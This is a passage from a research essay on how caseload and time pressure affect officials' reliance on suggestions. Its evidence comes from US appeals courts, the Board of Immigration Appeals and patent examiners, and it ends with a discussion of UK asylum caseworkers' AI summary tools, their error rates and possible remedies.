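Weaker civil appeals arriving at the same time could also explain the fall. Huang left out prisoners' cases because new laws had recently changed them. The number of other civil appeals showed no sudden change and declined gently, as it did elsewhere. The fall also remained when Huang excluded appeals by people without lawyers, which tend to be weaker and get special handling, and appeals involving the government, whose lawyers may have been busy with the immigration cases (second and third rows of the table).

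In an earlier crisis, between 1996 and 1998, five of the Second Circuit's thirteen seats became vacant. Reversals fell sharply, then recovered when four new judges arrived. Both the departures and the appointments raised the court's share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, so a change in politics can't easily explain why reversals fell and then rose.

We can't tell whether the extra affirmances were mistakes, because nobody knows which of the district courts' rulings were wrong. Huang thinks deferring more may even be sensible. An appeal judge's main advantage over a trial judge is having more time to think, and a surge in cases takes some of that time away. The appeal judge then has more reason to defer, just as the reviewer in the worked example has more reason to follow the aid when pressure makes her own answers worse.

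The data also don't identify individual judges. Law clerks and staff attorneys do much of a circuit's work, and the change may have come from how they prepared cases. A busy court might also have decided its easy cases first. That explanation is less likely because the fall remained when Huang grouped appeals by filing date instead of decision date, though he leaves the question open.

### How much busier the judges were

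Lavie (2016), in *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, studied the same surge and came to a different conclusion. The Second Circuit's reversal rate fell by only 1.3 percentage points, about a third of Huang's estimate. Lavie also found that the Second Circuit took longer to decide cases and that judges in the Ninth Circuit dissented less often.

Jon Newman, a senior judge on the Second Circuit, objected to the suggestion that his court's work had got worse. In *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (Newman, 2017), he counted the cases on the court's calendars and found that although filings had risen by 66%, the number of cases reaching panels of judges had risen by only 16%, from 1,325 to 1,531 a year. The court began sending immigration cases to judges in regular batches only on September 30, 2005, when Huang's data end.

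Newman made this point in reply to Lavie, but it is a bigger problem for Huang. The number of cases before the judges rose by about a sixth, which seems too little to eliminate nearly four in ten reversals. The staff may have felt the surge more than the judges did. Huang quotes a staff attorney who remembered narrow paths between mountains of briefs in the court's offices. If the staff were overloaded, they may have prepared cases less thoroughly for the judges, even if the judges themselves were not much busier.

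Newman also disputes that reversing takes more work than affirming, because an opinion that reverses can deal with one winning argument, while one that affirms has to answer all the loser's main arguments. He lists four reversals of 3 to 7 pages and four affirmances of 20 to 35 pages. He chose these examples himself, and they are all full opinions, but courts can also affirm in a single line, which is surely the quickest option.

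Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, reexamined the official records that Huang had used and found the same two falls in reversals in the Second Circuit. But in CourtListener, a free database that holds nearly all published opinions and far fewer unpublished ones, the number of reversals stayed flat throughout. Howell attributes the difference to gaps in the database. Most of the lost reversals may instead have been in unpublished decisions, which are usually more routine. In that case, the judges would have kept up their scrutiny of the cases they considered important and reduced it in the others.

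Howell's own test examined whether easing the workload changed reversal rates. In 24 state appeal courts, each judgeship legislators added raised the reversal rate by an estimated half a percentage point or less, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.3 points. A large expansion could therefore have had a substantial effect or none.

The official records show that the Second Circuit reversed less often both when it was short of judges and when it was short of time. It is less certain how much the reversal rate fell in the second case, and whether the Ninth Circuit's rate also fell when it was short of time. Because only two circuits had a surge of cases, it is also hard to rule out some other change that affected both.

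### One reader instead of three

The surge began at the Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department body that reviews the rulings of immigration judges. When a judge has ordered someone deported, that order is the suggestion, and the Board accepts it by dismissing the appeal. Board members also get a second suggestion from a staff attorney, who reads the file first and proposes a decision. This puts them in much the same position as the official with the draft refusal.

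Panels of three members used to decide every appeal. In 1999, the Department of Justice (1999) began letting one member affirm a ruling without writing an opinion if the result was correct and any errors were harmless. In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft proposed making single-member review the normal method, to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases. The Department of Justice (2002) defended this by citing a retired Board member's testimony that the overwhelming majority of immigration judges' decisions were correct.

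That testimony may be right about immigration judges in general, but the Board sees only appealed rulings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, the Board rejected 59% of appeals in October 2001 and 86% a year later. The newspaper also found that unexplained rulings rose from 9% of decisions in February 2002 to 38% in March, and to more than half by August. On one day in October, a single member signed more than 50 decisions, or one every ten or eleven minutes over a nine-hour day. The department replied that the date on a decision is the day it was mailed, not necessarily the day it was made.

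The averages suggest that the episode was not a simple case of haste, though those 50 decisions make it look like one. Ashcroft and his former adviser Kris Kobach (2009), defending the reforms in *A More Perfect System*, report that the Board completed 2,649 cases a month in the 2001 fiscal year and 4,314 in 2003. The Board shrank from 19 members in early 2002 to 11 in April 2003. If it had 19 members in 2001 and averaged 14 in 2003, completed cases per member more than doubled, from about 140 a month to 310.

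However, many of the earlier cases had needed three readers. By Ashcroft and Kobach's count, the Board decided 15,372 of its 31,789 cases in 2001 under the single-member procedure. If three members considered each of the others, every member had about 280 files a month. If one member decided every case in 2003, the figure was about 310. Each member's workload may therefore have grown by only a tenth or so, or somewhat more if we count the cases that still went to panels. The biggest change was in the number of members who looked at each case, which fell from an average of two to little more than one.

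A single Board member can miss errors that a panel of three would catch, even when working at the same pace. Suppose a wrong deportation order reaches the Board and each member has a 30% chance of noticing the error. If any member who notices can persuade the others, a panel of three will catch it 66% of the time, compared with 30% for one member. An anonymous Board member similarly told the Los Angeles Times that having one person decide instead of three leaves more room for error.

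The single-member figures for 2001 are uncertain, though. Ashcroft and Kobach state that single members affirmed without opinion in over 58% of that year's cases, which conflicts with both their own count of 15,372 (48%) and the newspaper's 9% for February 2002. If the 58% is right, the Board was already using this quick method heavily before its rejection rate rose, so the method is a less likely cause of the rise. If the 9% is typical, members had more panel work before the reform than the calculation assumes, and their caseloads may have shrunk.

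### Other changes at the Board

A rule change also made appeals harder to win. From September 2002, the Board could no longer review the facts afresh and could overturn an immigration judge's findings only if they were "clearly erroneous". Fewer appeals would succeed under that standard even if members had unlimited time. But the new standard can't explain the whole rise in rejections, because summary rulings multiplied in March, six months before it took effect, and the Los Angeles Times reports that rejections rose with them.

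Disagreeing with an immigration judge also became more work, because a single member could affirm a decision alone but usually had to refer the case to a panel of three to reverse it. The participants who had to type in a correct figure before rejecting the AI's also raised fewer objections, even though they had no backlog.

Members also had reason to fear for their jobs, because Ashcroft planned to cut the Board to 11 and had said that productivity would help determine who stayed. That fear may have led them to sign more decisions even if they weren't tired or short of time. Critics feared that the cuts would target members sympathetic to immigrants, which would have lowered the success rate by changing who decided the cases. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to follow the same members from month to month on similar cases, which the published totals don't allow.

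Ashcroft and Kobach argue that the reforms did not reduce accuracy, because the federal courts kept affirming more than 90% of the Board decisions they reviewed. The figure comes from the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006), which also reports that the share of Board decisions people took to court rose from about 5% to 30%. If the courts overturned 8% of the decisions they reviewed in both periods, they overturned 4 of every 1,000 Board decisions before the reforms and 24 of every 1,000 afterwards.

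That still doesn't prove that the Board made six times as many mistakes. People may have gone to court to delay deportation, and many earlier mistakes may have gone unchallenged. The courts are also an imperfect check on the Board. Only the immigrant can appeal, so the courts never see cases in which the Board wrongly let someone stay. Most of the extra cases also went to the two circuits that, by Huang's account, were now letting more civil rulings stand.

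By 2005, the Board had cut affirmances without opinion to under 20% of its decisions. The Justice Department changed its appeal procedures again in February 2026, in a rule that the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies (2026) calls unlawful.

### Patent examiners who lose time when they are promoted

Huang's judges and the Board members accepted a suggestion by turning down an appeal, whereas examiners at the US patent office accept one by granting a patent. An application is a claim to have invented something new, and the law presumes that it meets the requirements. To reject it, an examiner must find a reason, typically by searching for earlier inventions, and explain it. If she runs out of time before she finds a reason, she is supposed to grant the patent.

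Examiners spend about 19 hours on an application on average, which can be too little to search all earlier inventions. The office expects senior examiners to work faster. Each promotion cuts the time for an application by 10% to 15%, and examiners at the top grade get about half as much time as those at the lowest grade.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study the effect of time. They followed individual examiners through promotions and found that the examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them after moving up. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the researchers had data on 1.4 million applications, and that examiners at grade 14 had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade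 7.

That last comparison can't isolate the effect of time, because the examiners at grade 14 differ from those at grade 7. Perhaps strict examiners find the job frustrating and leave, so that mostly lenient ones reach the top. Following the same examiners through their promotions removes this problem, since someone who was always lenient would have been lenient before the promotion too.

The effect of experience is harder to separate from the effect of having less time. Written Description (2014), a law blog, notes that Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that experienced examiners grant more patents, apparently not just because of who stays in the job. An examiner may learn over the years that most objections fail, or get tired of arguing with applicants' lawyers. But experience grows gradually, while the time allowance drops on promotion. If an examiner's grant rate jumps when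 she is promoted and changes little between promotions, the shorter allowance is the more likely cause.

Promotion also raises an examiner's pay and status, though, and her managers may supervise her less. She might then grant a patent that she would previously have expected a supervisor to question. To rule this out, the office could randomly choose some examiners to get more time without a promotion, or to be promoted without a cut in their time.

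Frakes and Wasserman also estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. They extrapolate this from promotions, which only reduce the time examiners are given. Examiners used to working fast might not return to long searches if given more time, just as participants in the experiment on treating sick aliens kept up nearly the same pace after their clocks were removed.

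If, as Frakes and Wasserman assume, examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, many of the extra patents are invalid. They also found that these patents were of below-average quality. Their study is therefore better evidence of harm than Huang's, which did not measure whether the extra affirmances were right.

The examiners must by law grant a patent if they find nothing wrong, so less searching leads to more grants even if they trust applicants no more than before. Similarly, an official who has to approve every draft in which she can't find an error would approve more drafts under a tight quota. Warning her not to trust the drafts would help only if she also had time to check them.

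### Lighter caseloads in Israel

Most of these natural experiments added work or took time away, but Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied a lighter caseload. In 2012, the Israeli judiciary appointed six senior registrars in two of its six magistrates' court districts, which substantially reduced the number of civil cases per judge there. The choice of districts was unrelated to their judges' performance, so the other four offer a fair comparison. Engel and Weinshall found that the lighter caseload significantly changed how judges handled cases and how they decided them.

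This confirms that caseload can affect outcomes, but it provides little evidence about reliance. A judge hearing a new civil claim has no earlier ruling to affirm. The nearest thing to a suggestion is the sum the plaintiff asks for, and the defendant usually proposes a different answer. To save time, a busy judge could accept the plaintiff's figure, dismiss the claim or press the two sides to settle. A change in who wins therefore doesn't show whether judges were relying on the suggestions presented to them.

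The study also can't fully separate the effect of a lighter workload from the effect of a different mix of cases. If the registrars took over the simplest cases, the judges would have been left with harder ones, and their decisions would have changed even if they had spent no more time on each. Huang avoided this problem by measuring outcomes in a type of case that was not part of the surge. Only two districts received registrars, so other local changes in 2012 could also have contributed to the results.

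## How asylum, immigration and benefits adjudicators work

Officials who decide asylum, immigration and benefit claims in bulk usually have a weekly or annual target, or a backlog that someone has promised to clear, rather than a timer on each case. Whether the experiments apply to them depends on how much time this leaves for each case, what they receive already written and how they learn of their mistakes.

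### Seven hundred cases a year

In October 2018, the US Justice Department began requiring immigration judges, who decide whether people can be deported, to complete at least 700 cases a year for a "satisfactory" rating. It dropped the requirement in October 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*.

A full-time judge works roughly 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave, so with 700 cases a year she has about 2 hours 34 minutes for each. In that time she must read the file, hold every hearing in the case, check anything her staff have prepared, and write or dictate a decision. If the hearings take 90 minutes, she has about an hour for everything else.

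Immigration judges now complete more cases than the old 700-case quota required. Owen (2025), in *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures*, a memo to the immigration courts from their acting director, calculates that 735 judges completed an average of 958 cases each in the 2024 fiscal year. That is under two hours per case. Owen takes this as proof that judges could "easily meet" the quota, but the figure doesn't measure how well they decided the cases.

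The memo set targets for whole courts rather than bringing back the individual quota. Courts should, for example, finish 95% of cases within a year, or within 60 days if the person is in detention. They should also complete 95% of full hearings on the date first scheduled, so a judge who takes another day for a difficult case lowers her court's score. Owen adds that the department continually monitors individual judges anyway.

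US immigration courts completed nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal year 2026, a record, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *EOIR Announces Fiscal Year 2026 Significant Accomplishments* (2026). They had also cut the backlog by over 678,000 cases since January 2025, when it stood at more than 4.18 million. If 735 judges had completed the year's cases, they would have had an average of about 80 minutes for each, although the number of judges changed during the year.

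These averages are a poor guide to any particular case. Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman (2026), in *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders*, describe "mega" hearings, in which one judge may have hundreds of cases in a day. Many people now get little more than a month to prepare instead of about six months, and record numbers miss their hearings and immediately receive deportation orders. Such an order may take only minutes. If 40% of a judge's 958 cases took ten minutes each, the other 575 would get about three hours each, more than the old quota allowed on average. Judges can therefore complete more cases by closing more of them unheard, without hurrying through any contested case.

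Benefits judges work at a similar pace. In 2007, the US Social Security Administration asked each of its disability judges to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year. By the same calculation, they have two and a half to three and a half hours per case, and the medical records alone can be hundreds of pages long.

### An asylum caseworker's week

In the United Kingdom, Home Office caseworkers interview asylum seekers and make the first decision on their claims. A 2022 pilot in Leeds raised output from 1.3 to 2.7 decisions per caseworker per week, according to the Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2026). Assuming a 37-hour week, the time per decision fell from about 28 hours to 14.

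The caseworker's fourteen hours are far more than an American judge's two, but she does more of the work herself. She prepares for the interview, conducts it, reviews the transcript, looks up conditions in the claimant's country and writes the decision. The interview is meant to take two hours. Figures in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) imply that reviewing the transcript takes about another 72 minutes, which brings the time spent on the claimant's account alone to over three hours.

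Decisions are slower on average nationally than in the Leeds pilot. EIN, an immigration law news service, reports that the Home Office granted protection or other leave to 42,394 people and refused 73,478 in the year to June 2026. The Home Office had 2,028 full-time-equivalent caseworkers at the end of 2025, so each decided the claims of an average of about 57 people, or roughly one a week. Training, repeat interviews and interviews that don't go ahead presumably take up much of the rest of their time.

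Asylum caseworkers feel short of time. Inspectors surveyed them shortly after managers raised their productivity targets in July 2025 (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, *An inspection of asylum casework*, 2026). Of the 252 who answered, 86% disagreed that the targets were at the right level, and 26% said they regularly met them. Senior managers told inspectors that the targets were achievable, and a later time-and-motion study supported the increase. Unhappy staff may also have been more likely to respond to the survey.

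The two-hour interview is better evidence that time limits affect the work. Between 54% and 62% of interviews ran over two hours in the six months to November 2025. Inspectors found files in which caseworkers had asked claimants to keep their answers short, and an internal review had found the same, with time pressure given as the reason. The Home Office replied that interviews averaged two hours and one minute and that its rules allowed up to three hours where necessary.

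Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7% of completed interviews required a second one. At an earlier inspection, when interviews had no time limit, the figure was 2.1%. If a second interview also takes two hours, repeats now add an average of 21 minutes per claim. Giving caseworkers another 20 minutes per interview would therefore take no more time overall if it prevented the repeats. It would probably prevent only some of them, because inspectors also blamed poor interviewing.

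Poor interviewing and weak decisions have causes other than haste. The Home Office hired over 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, and shortened their training. Many left before they had learned the job. In the period to May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the role. The rate had fallen to 22% by December 2025, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarizes parliamentary papers.

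The Home Office wants 75% of sampled decisions to be satisfactory. Inspectors calculated that 54% met that standard in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%. The inspectors found that another 40% had serious faults but probably the right outcome, and 6% were unsatisfactory and wrong. Nobody can say how much of the shortfall is due to time pressure, because new staff, short training and higher targets came at the same time.

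Faster decisions have also shifted the backlog towards appeals. The number of people waiting for a first decision fell from just under 125,000 to around 64,000 during 2025 (Migration Observatory, *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog*, 2026). Open asylum appeals reached 90,341 by the end of June 2026 (Jones, *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*, 2026). The rise in appeals doesn't prove that first decisions have become worse, because more refusals lead to more appeals even if every refusal is right.

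### What arrives already written

Prewritten material can reach an official before or after she forms a view. A member of the US Board of Immigration Appeals starts from a staff attorney's proposed decision. In Social Security cases, staff also commonly write the decision, but the judge first tells them what to decide. She still has to check that the draft gives her reasons correctly, but the draft is less likely to have influenced her decision.

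British caseworkers have semi-scripted guides for interviews, and over 80% of those surveyed found them helpful. Inspectors worried that caseworkers who follow a script may not listen. A script affects which facts get into the file, even though it doesn't recommend a decision. If the caseworker doesn't ask a question, a later reader has no answer to check.

Caseworkers also have two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Neither recommends granting or refusing a claim, but lawyers pointed out in a March 2026 opinion for the Open Rights Group, a campaign organization, that both create new text. A summary is in effect a suggestion about what the claimant said, so a caseworker who relies on it may accept a false sentence (a commission error) or overlook a threat that it leaves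 out (an omission error).

### The Home Office's trials

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024, each in two offices that were available to take part:

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
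| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |

Summaries cut the time for reviewing a transcript by 32%. Of the 26 users who responded to a survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in its content. Caseworkers trusted the search tool more. In the survey on that tool, 79% were confident that it represented the official country notes accurately, and 5% were not.

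Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked them all and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected claimants, but it meant the pilot could hardly test whether caseworkers notice a bad summary. The Home Office compared a sample of decisions from each group, found similar quality and concluded that the summaries had done no harm. It published neither the sample size nor the results, and even a large sample would mainly have shown how caseworkers decide when faulty summaries have already been removed.

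The evidence on over-reliance came from interviews, in which none of the 11 caseworkers asked about the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of such influence, as illustrated by the participants who grew more confident with an unreliable chatbot. Caseworkers also logged their own times, and the Home Office does not report assigning them to groups at random.

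Ministers have emphasized both the 23 minutes saved and the rule that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, sees a contradiction between the two. The 23 minutes came out of time spent reviewing transcripts, so he argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

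That goes slightly too far, because a reader who already knows the outline of a story can get through it faster without skipping anything. The caseworker has often heard the story before, as 73% of those surveyed said their office always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. But cutting the time by nearly a third is a lot for a document that can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office could have logged which pages caseworkers opened, as Lyell and colleagues did with medical students, to find out whether they were reading faster or reading less.

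### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Both run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so a newer model might make fewer mistakes. Inspectors found that, before getting these tools, some caseworkers had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, which the Home Office does not allow.

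Nobody now screens every summary before a caseworker sees it. Specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout, and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that failed or raised doubts went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Those 30 are about 15% of the 203 checked, still above the 9% failure rate in the pilot.

The two rates use different standards. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. Under the newer rules, a summary fails if it is inconsistent with the interview or not useful for getting to know the case. Reviewers also score whether the summary covers the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score here can't make it fail. The newer check may therefore miss the errors a busy caseworker is least likely to notice.

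The Open Rights Group puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3%, which is probably too low. Illingworth's version of the calculation assumes 17,515 cases a month, but the Home Office decided the claims of fewer than 10,000 people a month in the year to June 2026. Using the Home Office figure, the share would be about half a percent or more. The true number of summaries is not public.

Claimants don't learn that the Home Office has used AI on their cases, so they can't correct the AI's summaries. Caseworkers can report problems to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even 15% of summaries are faulty, there must have been thousands of faults. Caseworkers may have noticed them but been too busy to report them, or they may not have noticed them.

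The Home Office says its asylum tools only help trained caseworkers navigate interviews and policy, and has promised to publish updated evaluations. The borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### From the laboratory to the office

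No experiment reproduces these conditions. Some of the differences should make officials more reliant on suggestions than participants were, and others less:

| In most experiments | In the office | Likely change in the effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds or minutes for each item | A quota for the week or year | Weaker on easy cases, uncertain on hard ones |
| A second task that can't wait | Calls and other files, some of which can | Weaker |
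| The evidence fits on one screen | Transcripts of 50 pages or more | Stronger |
| A session of an hour or less | Months or years of similar cases | Stronger if suggestions are usually right |
| Little or no practice at the task | From a few weeks' practice to decades | Weaker for skilled officials |
| A stated or observable error rate | An unknown error rate | Could go either way |
| Sometimes immediate feedback | Late feedback or none | Stronger |
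| A small bonus for accuracy | A duty to the claimant and a target to meet | Could go either way |

A weekly quota, like an overall time limit on a set of faces, lets an official save time on simple claims for the difficult ones. This should protect the difficult claims if she can identify them, but a summary that omits a threat makes a difficult claim look simple. A quota also lets her put off the hardest files until the end of the month, when she has the least time left.

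Interruptions probably affect adjudicators less than second tasks affect participants in experiments, because adjudicators can often finish a paragraph before they answer the phone. A long gap between the interview and the decision is more serious. Soon after an interview, adjudicators can compare the summary with their own memory. After two months and dozens of other interviews, they may have little to compare it with except the transcript, which they hoped the summary would save them from rereading.

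Practice should help, but pathologists with 15 years' experience are a poor model for a caseworker who leaves after 11 months. She may be more like the beginners in the luggage and face-matching experiments, though she must also learn the law. An experienced immigration judge is more like the pathologists.

Caseworkers who don't know how often a tool is wrong may check its output too little if they assume an official tool must be reliable, or ignore it even when it is right if they have heard about the tool's failures. In the inspectors' survey, 29% of respondents agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 8% disagreed, and most of the rest had no opinion or had not used any.

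It is also unclear whether the stakes make caseworkers more careful. Fear of error made Kruglanski and Freund's participants more careful, and a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger. But managers see missed targets every week, while they learn of a wrong refusal much later, if at all. At the time of the inspection, 311 caseworkers were on formal performance improvement plans.

### Changing the work

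The most direct remedy is to reserve time for checking. At the Leeds pilot's pace, the summaries would save a caseworker about an hour a week, which she could spend comparing one of that week's two or three summaries with its full transcript. But if her manager raises her target to match the time saved, she loses that hour, and the office works faster but checks less.

Extra time may not be enough by itself. It barely helped Rastogi and colleagues' participants when the AI gave a wrong answer with low confidence, unless they could also see that the confidence was low. The patent examiners' promotions suggest that time matters more in work where people have to search for objections, as caseworkers often do. An office could therefore give extra hours to claims with a known complication, such as several grounds for asylum or a disputed nationality. Inspectors recommended reviewing working practices,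 and complexity was consistently the only identifiable reason for suspended interviews in their data.

Making each check faster could help even if caseworkers get no extra time. The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers said this was why the tool saved them so little time. With page references, a caseworker could check a sentence in seconds. But references would not show what the summary left out, so she would still need to read at least part of the transcript without using the summary as a guide.

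Audits catch errors that officials miss, but they currently cover few of each official's decisions. The Home Office aims to check 2% of decisions, and the inspectors' figures cover 3,040 checks in a year. That is plenty for estimating quality across the country, but it averages about one and a half decisions for each of some 2,000 caseworkers. A typical caseworker who leaves may therefore have had only one or two decisions checked. An office that wanted individuals to learn from audits would need to check perhaps ten times as many decisions, or concentrate on new staff.

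Audits of decisions also need checking. Senior caseworkers rechecked the specialists' assessments of decisions and rated only 38% of those assessments satisfactory. In another exercise, a central team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and judged that 37 had too little evidence behind them, whereas routine sampling of all decisions rated 6% wrong. The 47 may have been unusual cases, or routine checks may be missing many errors. Either way, offices should audit grants as well as refusals, because hardly anyone appeals against a grant.

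An audit of AI summaries would have to compare them with transcripts. The Home Office regularly checks whether caseworkers considered all the evidence, but that check doesn't cover the summary itself. Reviewers should also be able to fail a summary for omitting an important fact.

Appeals could provide feedback at no extra cost, but since the Home Office changed its casework system, it has been unable to send appeal results back to the offices that made the decisions. It expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Even then, with 90,341 appeals open, many results will arrive after the caseworker who made the decision has left. Quick audits are therefore more useful to caseworkers, while appeal results can help the people who train their successors.

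Asking for an independent first judgment has the best experimental support of these remedies. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, it reduced over-reliance under time pressure, but people took longer. When a backlog grows, offices tend to drop requirements that slow everyone down.

The caseworker who conducts an asylum interview has already heard the evidence, so she could spend five minutes afterwards writing down the main facts, her doubts and what she still needs to check before opening the interview summary. Writing down facts instead of a verdict would make her less likely to get attached to a first impression of the claimant. If her notes mention a threat that the summary leaves out, she has a reason to check the transcript. The Home Office did not try this in its pilots, but it could randomly assign some caseworkers to write such notes and count how many faulty summaries each group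 reports.
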